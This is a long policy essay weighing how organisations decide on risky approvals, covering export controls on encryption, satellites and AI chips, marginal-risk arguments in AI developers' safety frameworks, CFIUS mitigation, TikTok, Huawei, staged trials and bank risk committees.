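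The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lists the evidence an exporter may submit, including foreign manufacturers' catalogs, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness depositions. A catalog can prove that a product exists, but it is weaker evidence of how many the manufacturer can deliver. Few exporters seem to submit such evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, a notice about the paperwork, allows for two respondents at 255 hours each.

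Sellers can make the argument less formally when they apply for a license. Mi-Yong Kim, the former Operating Committee chair, writes in the Bass, Berry & Sims article that if a commercial item has a widely available substitute, denying the license harms the American exporter and helps a foreign competitor without keeping the item from the buyer. Kim describes considering this as part of Commerce's role when the dangerous use is indirect. If a license would clearly harm American forces or contribute to weapons of mass destruction, Commerce votes to deny it regardless of the economic cost.

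Congress has accepted much of the sellers' argument. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* on export controls requires full consideration of their effect on the economy, and the same part of the Code acknowledges that one country's controls on widely available items are generally less effective. But Congress's remedy is to get other countries to adopt the same controls. An earlier statute, in the U.S. Code (2014), stated that the government should eliminate foreign availability through negotiation whenever possible. The United States had already tried this in 1949. According to a history from the National Academies Press, the United States recognized that its controls would fail if other countries sold the same goods freely, so it joined its allies in creating a committee, CoCom, to restrict exports to the Communist bloc.

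### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the US government treated most of this software as a munition, and companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of that length has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

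Software companies said that foreign customers would buy stronger products elsewhere, and such products existed. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in June 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. They identified strong algorithms in at least 167 of them, about a fifth, so the total count is weak evidence of comparable quality.

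In its 1996 report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the National Research Council estimated that export controls reduced sales by at least a few hundred million dollars a year, and it expected the losses to grow. It also found that the controls weakened encryption inside the United States, because vendors preferred to sell one version worldwide. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them, and making it easy to export products with 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys.

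The council's distinction between separate security products and encryption built into ordinary software explains why both sides were partly right. A determined adversary, such as a spy or a drug cartel, could install a foreign product or download a free program that was good enough. But millions of people used whatever came with their browser or word processor, a market American firms dominated, and intelligence agencies could also read those users' unprotected messages. Refusal did little to keep strong encryption from spies and cartels, but it probably delayed its spread to ordinary users.

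President Clinton's administration rejected the foreign-availability argument in Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control in November 1996. The order stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available, and it exempted encryption from the usual foreign-availability rules. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days, so even the council's recommended standard was obsolete. Yet in January 2000, the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most foreign markets after a technical review.

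The government relaxed the controls before foreign competitors had much time to take the market, so American software companies' continued lead doesn't prove that the industry exaggerated its warnings, though supporters of the controls could cite it that way. The intelligence that agencies gained from the delay remains secret, so nobody outside government can compare it with the lost sales.

### Commercial satellites after 1999

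The satellite controls lasted longer and are better evidence of how refusal affects competitors. A Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed in February 1996, and American companies took part in the investigation. Congress feared that their advice would also improve China's missiles, so it moved commercial satellites back to the Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled military goods, effective March 1999. Selling a satellite, even to an ally, then required much the same kind of license as selling a weapon.

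American companies' share of the commercial satellite market fell from an average of 83% before the change to 50% afterward, according to Ryan Zelnio in The Space Review (2006). The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated in 2012 that manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. A 2007 government survey of the industry produced a much smaller figure, about $2.4 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or around $600 million a year. The controls weren't the only cause of the decline, since satellite orders collapsed worldwide when the telecommunications bubble burst and European manufacturers were improving anyway.

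Refusal did help to create a substitute. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space developed satellites that it advertised as free of parts covered by the American arms regulations, so that customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. One of them, Chinasat 6B, was launched on a Long March rocket in 2007. But some of the parts in these satellites came from the American electronics company Aeroflex, which had exported them without authorization. In 2013, Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over these and other unauthorized exports, and Thales Alenia Space gave up the product line.

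The controls also achieved some of what Congress wanted. After June 1999, no American-built commercial satellite flew on a Long March, and China didn't launch another foreign-built commercial satellite until 2005. More importantly, even an equivalent European satellite didn't replace the help that Congress most feared, which was American engineers explaining why a rocket had failed.

In 2012, the Defense and State Departments advised Congress that most commercial communications satellites could safely leave the Munitions List. The satellites came off the list in 2014, but the ban on exports to China stayed. This suggests that the mistake was largely in controlling sales to allies, where the security gain was small and customers could buy from other suppliers.

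### What carries over to AI

A country can't copy AI chips the way it can copy encryption software. One copy of a program can supply every user in a country, but training and running AI models takes large numbers of chips, so a foreign chip of equal quality still fails the legal test if too few exist. The satellite case is closer because production was difficult and few firms could manage it. But those firms were in allied countries, and the United States could try to persuade their governments. Nvidia's main prospective rival in China is China's own industry, and the United States can't stop that industry's growth through negotiation.

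An AI model is more like encryption if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy it. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, though, the developer can refuse dangerous requests and cut off an abuser. A rival model with equal abilities and equally good safeguards doesn't give an attacker a substitute for an unprotected one. Both histories concern gradual losses of intelligence and military advantage, so neither shows how to treat a single use that could kill thousands of people.

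### Marginal risk

The AI version of the argument uses the term marginal risk, the risk that one actor adds given what others already supply. The term became central to the debate over open weights, where critics of restrictions objected that many warnings described what a model could do but not what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defenses, then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. When they applied the method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped some of the steps.

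The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used similar reasoning in July 2024, when it found too little evidence to restrict open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. One example of the kind of evidence involved is a RAND experiment published that year, in which teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. RAND found no statistically significant difference in the viability of their plans. The experiment tested models from 2023, so it can't show that newer ones are harmless.

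The choice of baseline can decide how much danger a model appears to add. An open model may add a great deal compared with a search engine but almost nothing compared with last month's open model. If every developer compares its model with the latest release, many small increases can add up to a large danger that no single comparison reveals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly avoids this problem. Its "High" threshold for biological and chemical danger is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later models don't make OpenAI's own look less dangerous.

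Rivals do affect the safeguards that OpenAI requires. Under section 4.3 of the framework, OpenAI may adjust them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must meet three conditions:

- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
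- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the company's earlier rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk. The conditions are real limits, particularly the public acknowledgment, which would let outsiders challenge the decision. But the framework doesn't define a meaningful increase, and the last condition only requires OpenAI to be more protective than a careless rival. If that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the condition.

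Rivals' releases can also affect the decision less visibly. Under section 4.2, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is to consider the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgment. These rules now matter for the most dangerous category as well as for High models, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

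Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies on such an argument when the industry's risk is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of going ahead, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge a high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. This helps prevent misleading reports, but it leaves open whether other companies' risks are unavoidable.

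### Five firms and one harm

Suppose five firms each release a model, and each release independently has a 0.3 chance of enabling the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

A firm that takes the other four releases as given calculates that the chance would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, without its own release. It therefore attributes 7 percentage points to its release. All five firms do the same calculation correctly, but their shares add up to 36 points, less than half of the total chance.

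The missing 47 points are the chance that two or more of the releases would each enable the catastrophe. In those cases, every firm can truthfully say that the catastrophe would have happened anyway, so no firm counts it. The problem is worse if the models are so similar that they help exactly the same attackers, because every firm then counts its own added risk as zero even though the total chance is 30%.

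Other ways of dividing the risk do add up to the total. If the firms release in turn and each counts the risk it adds to that of earlier releases, the counts are 30, 21, 15, 10 and 7 points, which sum to 83. But the first firm's count is then about four times the last firm's for identical conduct. An equal division gives each firm about 17 points, which seems fairer but doesn't show what would happen if one firm held back. Marginal risk does show this, but a firm, or a regulator reading five separate reports, would be wrong to treat it as a measure of responsibility or of the total danger.

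Firms should treat benefits the same way. If four rivals offer models good enough to make the harm nearly inevitable, those models probably provide most of the benefits too. A firm that counts only the 7 points of risk it adds, but all the good its customers get from its model, is using two baselines.

### What one firm's refusal changes

A firm can accept all of this and reply that its refusal would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 83% to 76%. Anthropic makes a version of this reply in its policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

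The reply is stronger for a firm with better safeguards. If its release has only a 0.1 chance of enabling the harm, it raises the total chance from 76% to about 78%. If its presence also persuades rivals to be more careful, cutting each one's chance from 0.30 to 0.27, the total falls to 74%. If competition from it instead makes rivals hurry, raising each one's chance to 0.33, the total reaches 82%. In both cases, the small change in rivals' behavior affects the total more than the firm's own release does.

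In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices, and also that being ahead "accelerates the field". As his main example of the first effect, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is plausible, but he runs Anthropic, whose strategy depends on it being true, and he gives no figures for either effect.

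Refusal also becomes more valuable as more firms join in:

| Firms releasing | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction if one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 7 points |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points |
| 1 | 30% | 30 points |

Suppose the catastrophe would cost 1,000 and each of the five firms' releases is worth 100. A firm that expects the other four to release would add an expected loss of only 72 by releasing too, so it releases. Together, the five releases bring benefits of 500 and an expected loss of 832, which no firm would choose for the group. If one firm credibly refuses, each of the other four releases adds an expected loss of 103, slightly more than it is worth. Those firms then have a reason to refuse too, so one refusal could lead all five to refuse. If each release were worth 150, three firms would have to refuse before the remaining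 two wanted to.

This works only if firms care about the whole loss. A firm that would bear a tenth of it counts a loss of at most 30, even when nobody else releases, so it releases whatever the others do. Promises and good examples won't change that, so the firms need a rule that binds all of them.

An agreement can lower the total chance without stopping the releases. If all five firms adopted safeguards that cut each one's chance from 0.3 to 0.1, the total would fall from 83% to 41%. One firm acting alone would lower it only to 78%. Even if only four took part, the total would still fall to 54%.

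AI companies have begun to ask for this kind of coordination. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Altman wanted the industry to put competition aside to address safety risks. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) proposes common measurements and incident reporting, which would help each firm check what the others are doing. Anthropic has promised to match or exceed its competitors' protections for its most capable models if it has strong evidence that all those competitors can make a strong safety case. That promise doesn't apply if even one competitor can't make such a case, though the policy says Anthropic may still choose to pause.

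Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Competitors that agree to delay products may violate antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from restricting supply together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A government with authority over all five firms would have less reason to take any of their releases as given. It could compare the combined benefits with the full 83%, but it would face the same problem with firms in other countries.

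## Approval with conditions, in stages or with a way back

An organization that can't agree on whether to judge a technology by its average case or its worst case can often change the proposal. It can add a condition or safeguard that lowers the risk (mitigation), open access in steps so that it learns something before it commits (staging), or keep the power to stop, which makes the decision at least partly reversible.

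Suppose a company has a product that would gain 100 if it is safe and lose 3,000 if it isn't, and the chance that it is unsafe is 4%. The expected value of releasing it to everyone is

0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 3,000 = −24

so the company should refuse under either rule. A safeguard that cut the chance of danger to 1% would raise the expected value to +69. If the company could instead stop the harm after a fifth of the loss, the expected value would be +72. A strict worst-case reasoner would still refuse, because some loss remains possible. In practice, security officials mostly argue about whether the safeguard would work against someone who wanted to defeat it.

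### What CFIUS requires of a condition

CFIUS may clear a foreign purchase only if no national security concern remains unresolved, and it relies mainly on mitigation. According to CFIUS, mitigation terms must be "reasonably calculated" to be effective and to let officials verify, monitor and enforce compliance.

A term can meet one of these requirements and fail another. An inspector can confirm that a factory is still in Ohio, but that doesn't help if the danger is that the buyer will learn how the product works. A ban on sharing know-how addresses that danger, but officials can't monitor every conversation. CFIUS therefore combines such bans with measures that officials can check, such as separate computer networks, advance approval of visits by foreign nationals, and a security officer inside the company. The company appoints this officer, but CFIUS expects the officer to put national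 security first and to meet officials without other company representatives present.

In 2025, CFIUS adopted conditions for 25 notices, about 12% of the total, but cleared only 15, about 7%, with an agreement. Most of the other conditions applied to deals that the parties were giving up, for example to protect the American business until the buyer had withdrawn. A&O Shearman describes the 12% as the share that needed mitigation to be cleared, but that figure includes these deals. Parties abandoned seven deals for lack of acceptable terms, about one for every two that CFIUS cleared with conditions.

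At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, compared with 79 in 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Even if no company had more than one visit, officials inspected only about one in six. CFIUS disclosed no fines for breaking an agreement in 2025, whereas its 2024 fines included $60 million, $18 million and $8.5 million. T-Mobile paid the largest for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly.

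Pillsbury cautions that CFIUS may have imposed fines without disclosing them, and thinks staff shortages during lapses in government funding explain the decline better than a change of policy does. But an agreement that officials could enforce when they signed it becomes weaker if they later lack the staff to check compliance. In 2023, Treasury official Paul Rosen told companies to expect "more compliance checks, questions, and site-visits", according to MLex (2026). The following year, Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that CFIUS had no documented committee-wide process for deciding on enforcement, and that this had made it difficult to respond to some violations.

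A high rate of compliance can also be misleading. Suppose 100 buyers accept the same terms. Ninety-six are harmless and comply, and four are hostile and secretly violate the terms. The compliance rate is 96%, but the terms have removed none of the danger. Inspections have to catch the few buyers that hide violations, and fines have to deter them. A $60 million fine may make a telephone company more careful, but a foreign intelligence service might consider it a reasonable price for the data.

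### TikTok's rejected data-security plan

TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, negotiated with the US government for more than two years over conditions that would have let it keep the app. Officials feared that China's government could obtain data about the app's 170 million American users or secretly manipulate what they watched. Under ByteDance's plan, known as Project Texas, a separate subsidiary would run the American business, and the software company Oracle would store the data and inspect the source code.

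The government rejected the plan, and in 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, described the government's reasons when it upheld the law. Officials accepted that the plan would reduce the risk somewhat, but they couldn't see enough of what ByteDance did in China to monitor its compliance, so they could do little to deter violations. Some American data would still have gone to ByteDance, and its employees, including some in China, would have kept writing the code.

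Oracle was supposed to complete its first review of the code within 180 days. After long technical discussions with Oracle, officials still doubted that the review would be adequate. They also believed that China could exert influence through the app's commercial features even if Oracle verified every line.

The plan also let the government order a temporary shutdown of the app if TikTok used unreviewed code or broke the rules for protected data, but this power had the same weakness. TikTok called it a remedy of unparalleled magnitude for a CFIUS agreement. Officials replied that it didn't let them act on their own assessment of the danger. It would also be of little use against violations they couldn't detect. Broader powers would have raised a different problem, because the court thought involving the government in the daily operation of a major communications platform might threaten free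 speech.

Officials admitted they had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. They relied on ByteDance's record elsewhere, which included acting on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. Former employees had also disclosed that TikTok staff shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could access. The government concluded that the plan would ultimately depend on trusting ByteDance, which it could not do.

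The evidence showed both an ability to do harm and some willingness to obey Beijing, so this was more than worst-case speculation. But the court did not decide whether the plan would have worked. It said it could "neither fault nor second guess" the government's judgment about whether officials could monitor and trust the company. The ruling is therefore good evidence of why officials lost confidence, but it does little to show that they were right.

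### The same app under new owners

On January 22, 2026, a new joint venture announced that it had completed a deal to keep TikTok running in the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% stake at which the 2024 law treats an app's owner as foreign-controlled. Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each took 15%. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors were to hold 30.1%, according to a memo that Fortune (2025) described.

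Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, finds that the deal largely follows Project Texas and differs mainly in ownership.

| Officials' objection to the earlier plan | Arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance executives would still direct the American business | A seven-member board with an American majority oversees the venture |
| ByteDance would keep developing the recommendation code | ByteDance still owns the algorithm, but the venture reviews the code and retrains the algorithm on US data |
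| Some American data would still reach ByteDance | Oracle stores US user data, but TikTok's global business keeps e-commerce and advertising |
| Officials could not monitor compliance | ByteDance has disclosed few details of the deal |

The new ownership addresses the problem of trust. Officials had predicted that the staff of the old subsidiary would give in to Chinese pressure, and a board that doesn't answer to ByteDance has more freedom to refuse. The new ownership does less to address concerns about the code, and the worry about commercial features applies at least as strongly now, because TikTok's global business will run some of them. Oracle also has a new conflict of interest, since it owns 15% of a business that would lose value if Oracle reported a serious problem. And the 2024 law requires a sale to end cooperation with ByteDance over the recommendation algorithm, which is hard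 to reconcile with ByteDance's continued ownership of the algorithm.

Congress has had trouble getting answers from TikTok's US venture. Rozen (2026), in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*, reported that the venture's security chief, Will Farrell, would appear before a House committee in September. The company unexpectedly pulled out, and its representatives are now due to attend a public round table on December 15, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026).

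Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Bytedance stories* that the security fears were a moral panic, since most people accepted the deal even though ByteDance kept a stake and users kept the same app. The fears may instead have been reasonable, and the Trump administration may have accepted a residual risk that its predecessor would not. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the details of the deal.

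### Huawei's equipment in British networks

Britain had much better access to the Huawei equipment it was worried about. The Chinese telecommunications company had supplied British networks since the mid-2000s. In 2010, it opened an evaluation center in Banbury, where staff with British security clearances searched its products for flaws. Huawei paid for the center and employed the staff. After a parliamentary committee criticized this as self-policing, the government set up an oversight board in 2014 under a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

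The center worked as intended, and its findings reduced the government's confidence in Huawei. In its 2019 annual report, the oversight board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library, which made it hard to know whether Huawei had fixed a flaw everywhere. Inspectors also had trouble confirming that the source code they examined produced the software running in the networks, so even a clean inspection couldn't prove that the equipment was safe. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

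In January 2020, the government still believed it could manage the risk. It decided to exclude Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the new 5G networks and to limit it to 35% of the rest. These restrictions required less trust than the inspections, because they limited the damage Huawei's equipment could do even if the inspectors missed something.

The United States tightened its sanctions in May, cutting Huawei off from chips made with American technology. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July, the British government banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027, though it did not claim to have discovered a Chinese attack.

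Politics may also have influenced the decision. American officials had warned that they might share less intelligence with countries that used Huawei, and dozens of Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled over the January policy. But the technical reason was plausible on its own, because the inspections depended on a stable supply chain, which another government could disrupt.

Britain could reverse its approval, but doing so was slow and expensive. The government estimated that its 2020 decisions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Operators had more than seven years to remove the equipment, so the order would not have protected them in a sudden crisis. The 35% limit would have made later removal cheaper, so it was worth having even while the government trusted the inspections.

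### What a trial is worth

Mitigation depends on knowing what the danger is, whereas a trial can help an organization find out. Suppose the company with the 4% chance of an unsafe product offers it to a small group first. The trial costs nothing if the product is safe and 100 if it is unsafe, and it always reveals the danger, so the company can cancel the full release. The expected value is now

0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 100 = +92

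The trial is worth 92 to the company rather than 116, the difference between −24 and +92, because without a trial the company would have refused to release the product and ended up with 0.

Real trials miss things. If this one reveals the danger only 70% of the time, an unsafe product costs 100 in seven cases out of ten and 3,000 in the other three:

0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 3,000) = about +57

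The trial is better than refusal if it would reveal the danger at least 21% of the time. With a 70% detection rate, the company could lose more than half of the benefit to delay and still do better than by refusing. An expected-value reasoner should therefore accept many imperfect trials, but a worst-case reasoner has reason to object, since the worst result is still a loss of 3,000.

An adaptive adversary can make the trial worthless by waiting until it ends. The trial then never reveals the danger, and the expected value returns to −24. A company that didn't realize this would assume a 70% detection rate and calculate, after a clean trial, that the chance of danger had fallen from 4% to 1.2% and that a full release was worth about +62. It would then release the product, even though the chance of danger was still 4%, above the break-even chance of 3.2%.

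A trial can still be better than refusal if patient adversaries account for only part of the danger (less than about 70% in this example). An attacker who waits also risks losing access or having someone else find the weakness first. The company can increase these risks by continuing to monitor after the trial and by not announcing when closer monitoring will end. It can also pay outsiders to attack the product during the trial, since they have no reason to hold back. A hostile investor could be just as patient in order to qualify for CFIUS's fast track.

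### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The product's main danger is accidental error. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

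Acne doesn't respond to being monitored, so the early patients are a reasonable guide to later ones if they are similar people. The pilot will probably find common errors. If the AI makes a particular mistake with 1% of patients, there is a 63% chance that the mistake will occur at least once in the first 100 cases and a 99% chance in the first 500. For a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, the chances are only 10% and 39%. The physician also has to recognize the mistake, so the true detection rates are lower.

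The checks loosen before the pilot can provide much evidence about rare errors. For the first 100 patients, the physician can stop a bad prescription. For the next 400, the physician sees it only after the AI has issued it. After those 500 patients, a physician may never see it. The looser checks are easier to accept because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from mistakes the pilot misses. The state is therefore relying on mitigation as well as staging.

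The same schedule would be a poor way to test an AI that prescribed opioids. Some patients would try to learn which symptoms to report, and dealers could wait until physicians were checking only a sample. A good record with the first 500 patients would then be weak evidence about the next 5,000. Before copying Utah's schedule, a regulator would need to ask who might gain by deceiving the system and whether they could wait until the checks were reduced.

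### The value of keeping a choice open

Staging is harder when even a small first step is permanent. Economists have an argument for caution in such cases that doesn't depend on pessimism. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Preserving the area lets people develop it later if they learn that this is worthwhile. The extra value of being able to act on later information is called option value. Claude Henry showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible actions too often.

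Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights. It would gain 100 by publishing if the model is safe and lose 300 if it isn't, and there is a 20% chance that the model is unsafe. The expected value of publishing now is 80 − 60, or +20. If the company compares this only with never publishing, it will publish. But suppose that after a year it would know whether the model is safe, and that publishing a safe model would by then be worth only 80. The company would publish only if the model was safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 80, or +64.

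Waiting is therefore worth 44 more than publishing now, even to someone who cares only about averages. A product team can thus accept a delay without agreeing that the worst case should decide the matter. But the delay has to produce information. If the company knew no more after a year than it does today, publishing then would be worth only 64 − 60, or +4, and it should publish now.

The delay also has to keep the choice open. When the United States restricted satellite exports, foreign manufacturers gained customers, and American companies couldn't automatically win them back once the rules changed. A startup may go out of business during a three-year wait for a license. If refusal is also hard to reverse, the organization has to compare what it would lose by refusing with what it would lose by approving.

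Option value can even favor secrecy about software flaws. An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret can still disclose it later, but it can't undo a disclosure. But the agency has this option only until someone else finds the flaw, so the argument becomes weaker as AI speeds up discovery.

### Acts that nobody can take back

A government can stop further shipments of AI chips by revoking an export license, but it can't undo earlier ones, and those chips can keep working for years. It can limit its exposure by approving small batches and checking where each one goes before approving another.

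Published model weights are harder to control because other people keep their copies even if the developer deletes its own. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers, as many AI companies do when they release models in stages, can still withdraw access, although users will keep whatever they have already learned. Secrets and personal data are also hard to take back once shared. Even if a court orders a foreign owner to sell a company, the owner's engineers will still know how the product works.

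Sellers can sometimes design a product so that its release can be reversed, but an adversary may be able to use the same mechanism. Some US lawmakers and policy analysts have proposed chips that the seller or the government could disable remotely. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, objected in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that such a switch would help hackers. Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want chips that the US government can turn off. The objection is still sound, because anyone who gained control of the switch could shut down every data center that depended on those chips.

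The company also has to be able to stop the product quickly enough to limit the harm. Suppose the unsafe product in the original example would do 300 of damage a day for ten days. If the company stops it after two days, it loses 600, and the expected value of a full release is +72. If it takes eight days, it loses 2,400, and the expected value falls to zero. The power to stop is worthless if an attacker can do all the damage in an hour, so the company needs to decide before release who can stop the product without calling a meeting.

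Even a clear power to stop a product may go unused once people depend on it. When the legal deadline for ByteDance to sell TikTok passed in January 2025, the company briefly took the app offline. Trump, who was about to take office, said he would extend the deadline, and TikTok came back while he looked for a deal.

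## Risk committees inside companies

A company may find it easier to stop a profitable activity if it has agreed in advance on how much loss it will accept. In banks and many other large companies, the board's risk committee sets this overall limit, often called the company's risk appetite. Managers turn it into smaller limits for each business unit, measure each unit's risks and report the results to the committee, which is supposed to challenge both the figures and the managers. US law requires large banks to have such a committee and a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

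*Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, 2023) describes the three "lines of defense" that banks often use to manage risk. The units that take risks manage them first, an independent risk department oversees those units, and internal auditors check that the system works. When a unit exceeds a limit, the company can reduce the risk, raise the limit or change how it measures the risk. Only reducing the risk makes the company safer, though a new measurement may be justified if the old one was wrong.

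### Measures for ordinary days and severe ones

Banks combine expected-value and worst-case reasoning by using different measures for ordinary and severe losses. Suppose a portfolio has these possible results over a month:

| Loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The expected loss is the average, 0.6 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.1. A bank treats this as a normal cost and tries to charge its customers enough to cover it.

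Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss a bank expects not to exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. The 95% VaR is the smallest amount for which there is at least a 95% chance of losing that much or less. In this example, the chance of losing nothing is 90% and the chance of losing 10 or less is 96%, so the VaR is 10. Like a cap on the probability of catastrophe, VaR does not reflect the size of the worst losses, so it would still be 10 if the loss of 300 were 3,000.

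Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, which at the 95% level means the worst 5%. These consist of the 1% chance of losing 300, the 3% chance of losing 50, and one percentage point of the chance of losing 10:

(1 × 300 + 3 × 50 + 1 × 10) ÷ 5 = 92

If the worst loss were 3,000, the expected shortfall would be 632. International banking regulators agreed in 2016 to use expected shortfall instead of VaR to set capital requirements for banks' trading, partly for this reason.

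VaR can also change a lot when the serious risks haven't changed. Suppose an analyst decides that the chance of losing 10 is only 1%, which raises the chance of losing nothing to 95%. The VaR falls from 10 to 0, but the expected shortfall stays at 92. A unit with a VaR limit could then take more risk.

In a stress test, the bank chooses a severe event, such as a deep recession, and calculates whether it could survive, without considering how likely the event is. If the event would cost 300 and the bank has only 200 in capital, it fails the test even though its VaR is 10. This is worst-case reasoning applied to a short list of plausible events, so the result depends on who chooses them.

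### Whether an independent risk officer helps

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with powerful risk managers take less risk. They collected data by hand on the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) and scored each one. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and met often. They used relative pay to indicate how much influence the officer had.

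Banks with high scores in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. From 2000 to 2008, a higher score also went with lower risk after the researchers accounted for size, profitability, the chief executive's pay incentives and permanent differences between banks. The version published in 2013, also called *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, extended the period to 1995–2010. It found that higher-scoring banks later had less risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets, so caution didn't seem to reduce their profits.

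These are correlations, however. A board that becomes more cautious may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year, in which case the promotion didn't cause the fall in risk. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but they couldn't assign strong risk officers to banks at random.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. Economists compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. They found that neither the committee nor the officer had a causal effect on risk.

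Both results could be right, because a law can make a bank appoint a chief risk officer but can't easily make the chief executive listen to one. A later study of US bank holding companies, *Risk governance*, found that performance improved significantly where boards adopted risk-appetite practices, and that the practices were strongly associated with the risk of extreme losses. That suggests boards should pay more attention to how they set and use limits than to whether a committee exists, although better-run banks may have been quicker to adopt the practices.

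### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had risk officers, many limits and a reputation for managing risk well. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out, also held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. Traders in London expanded this portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

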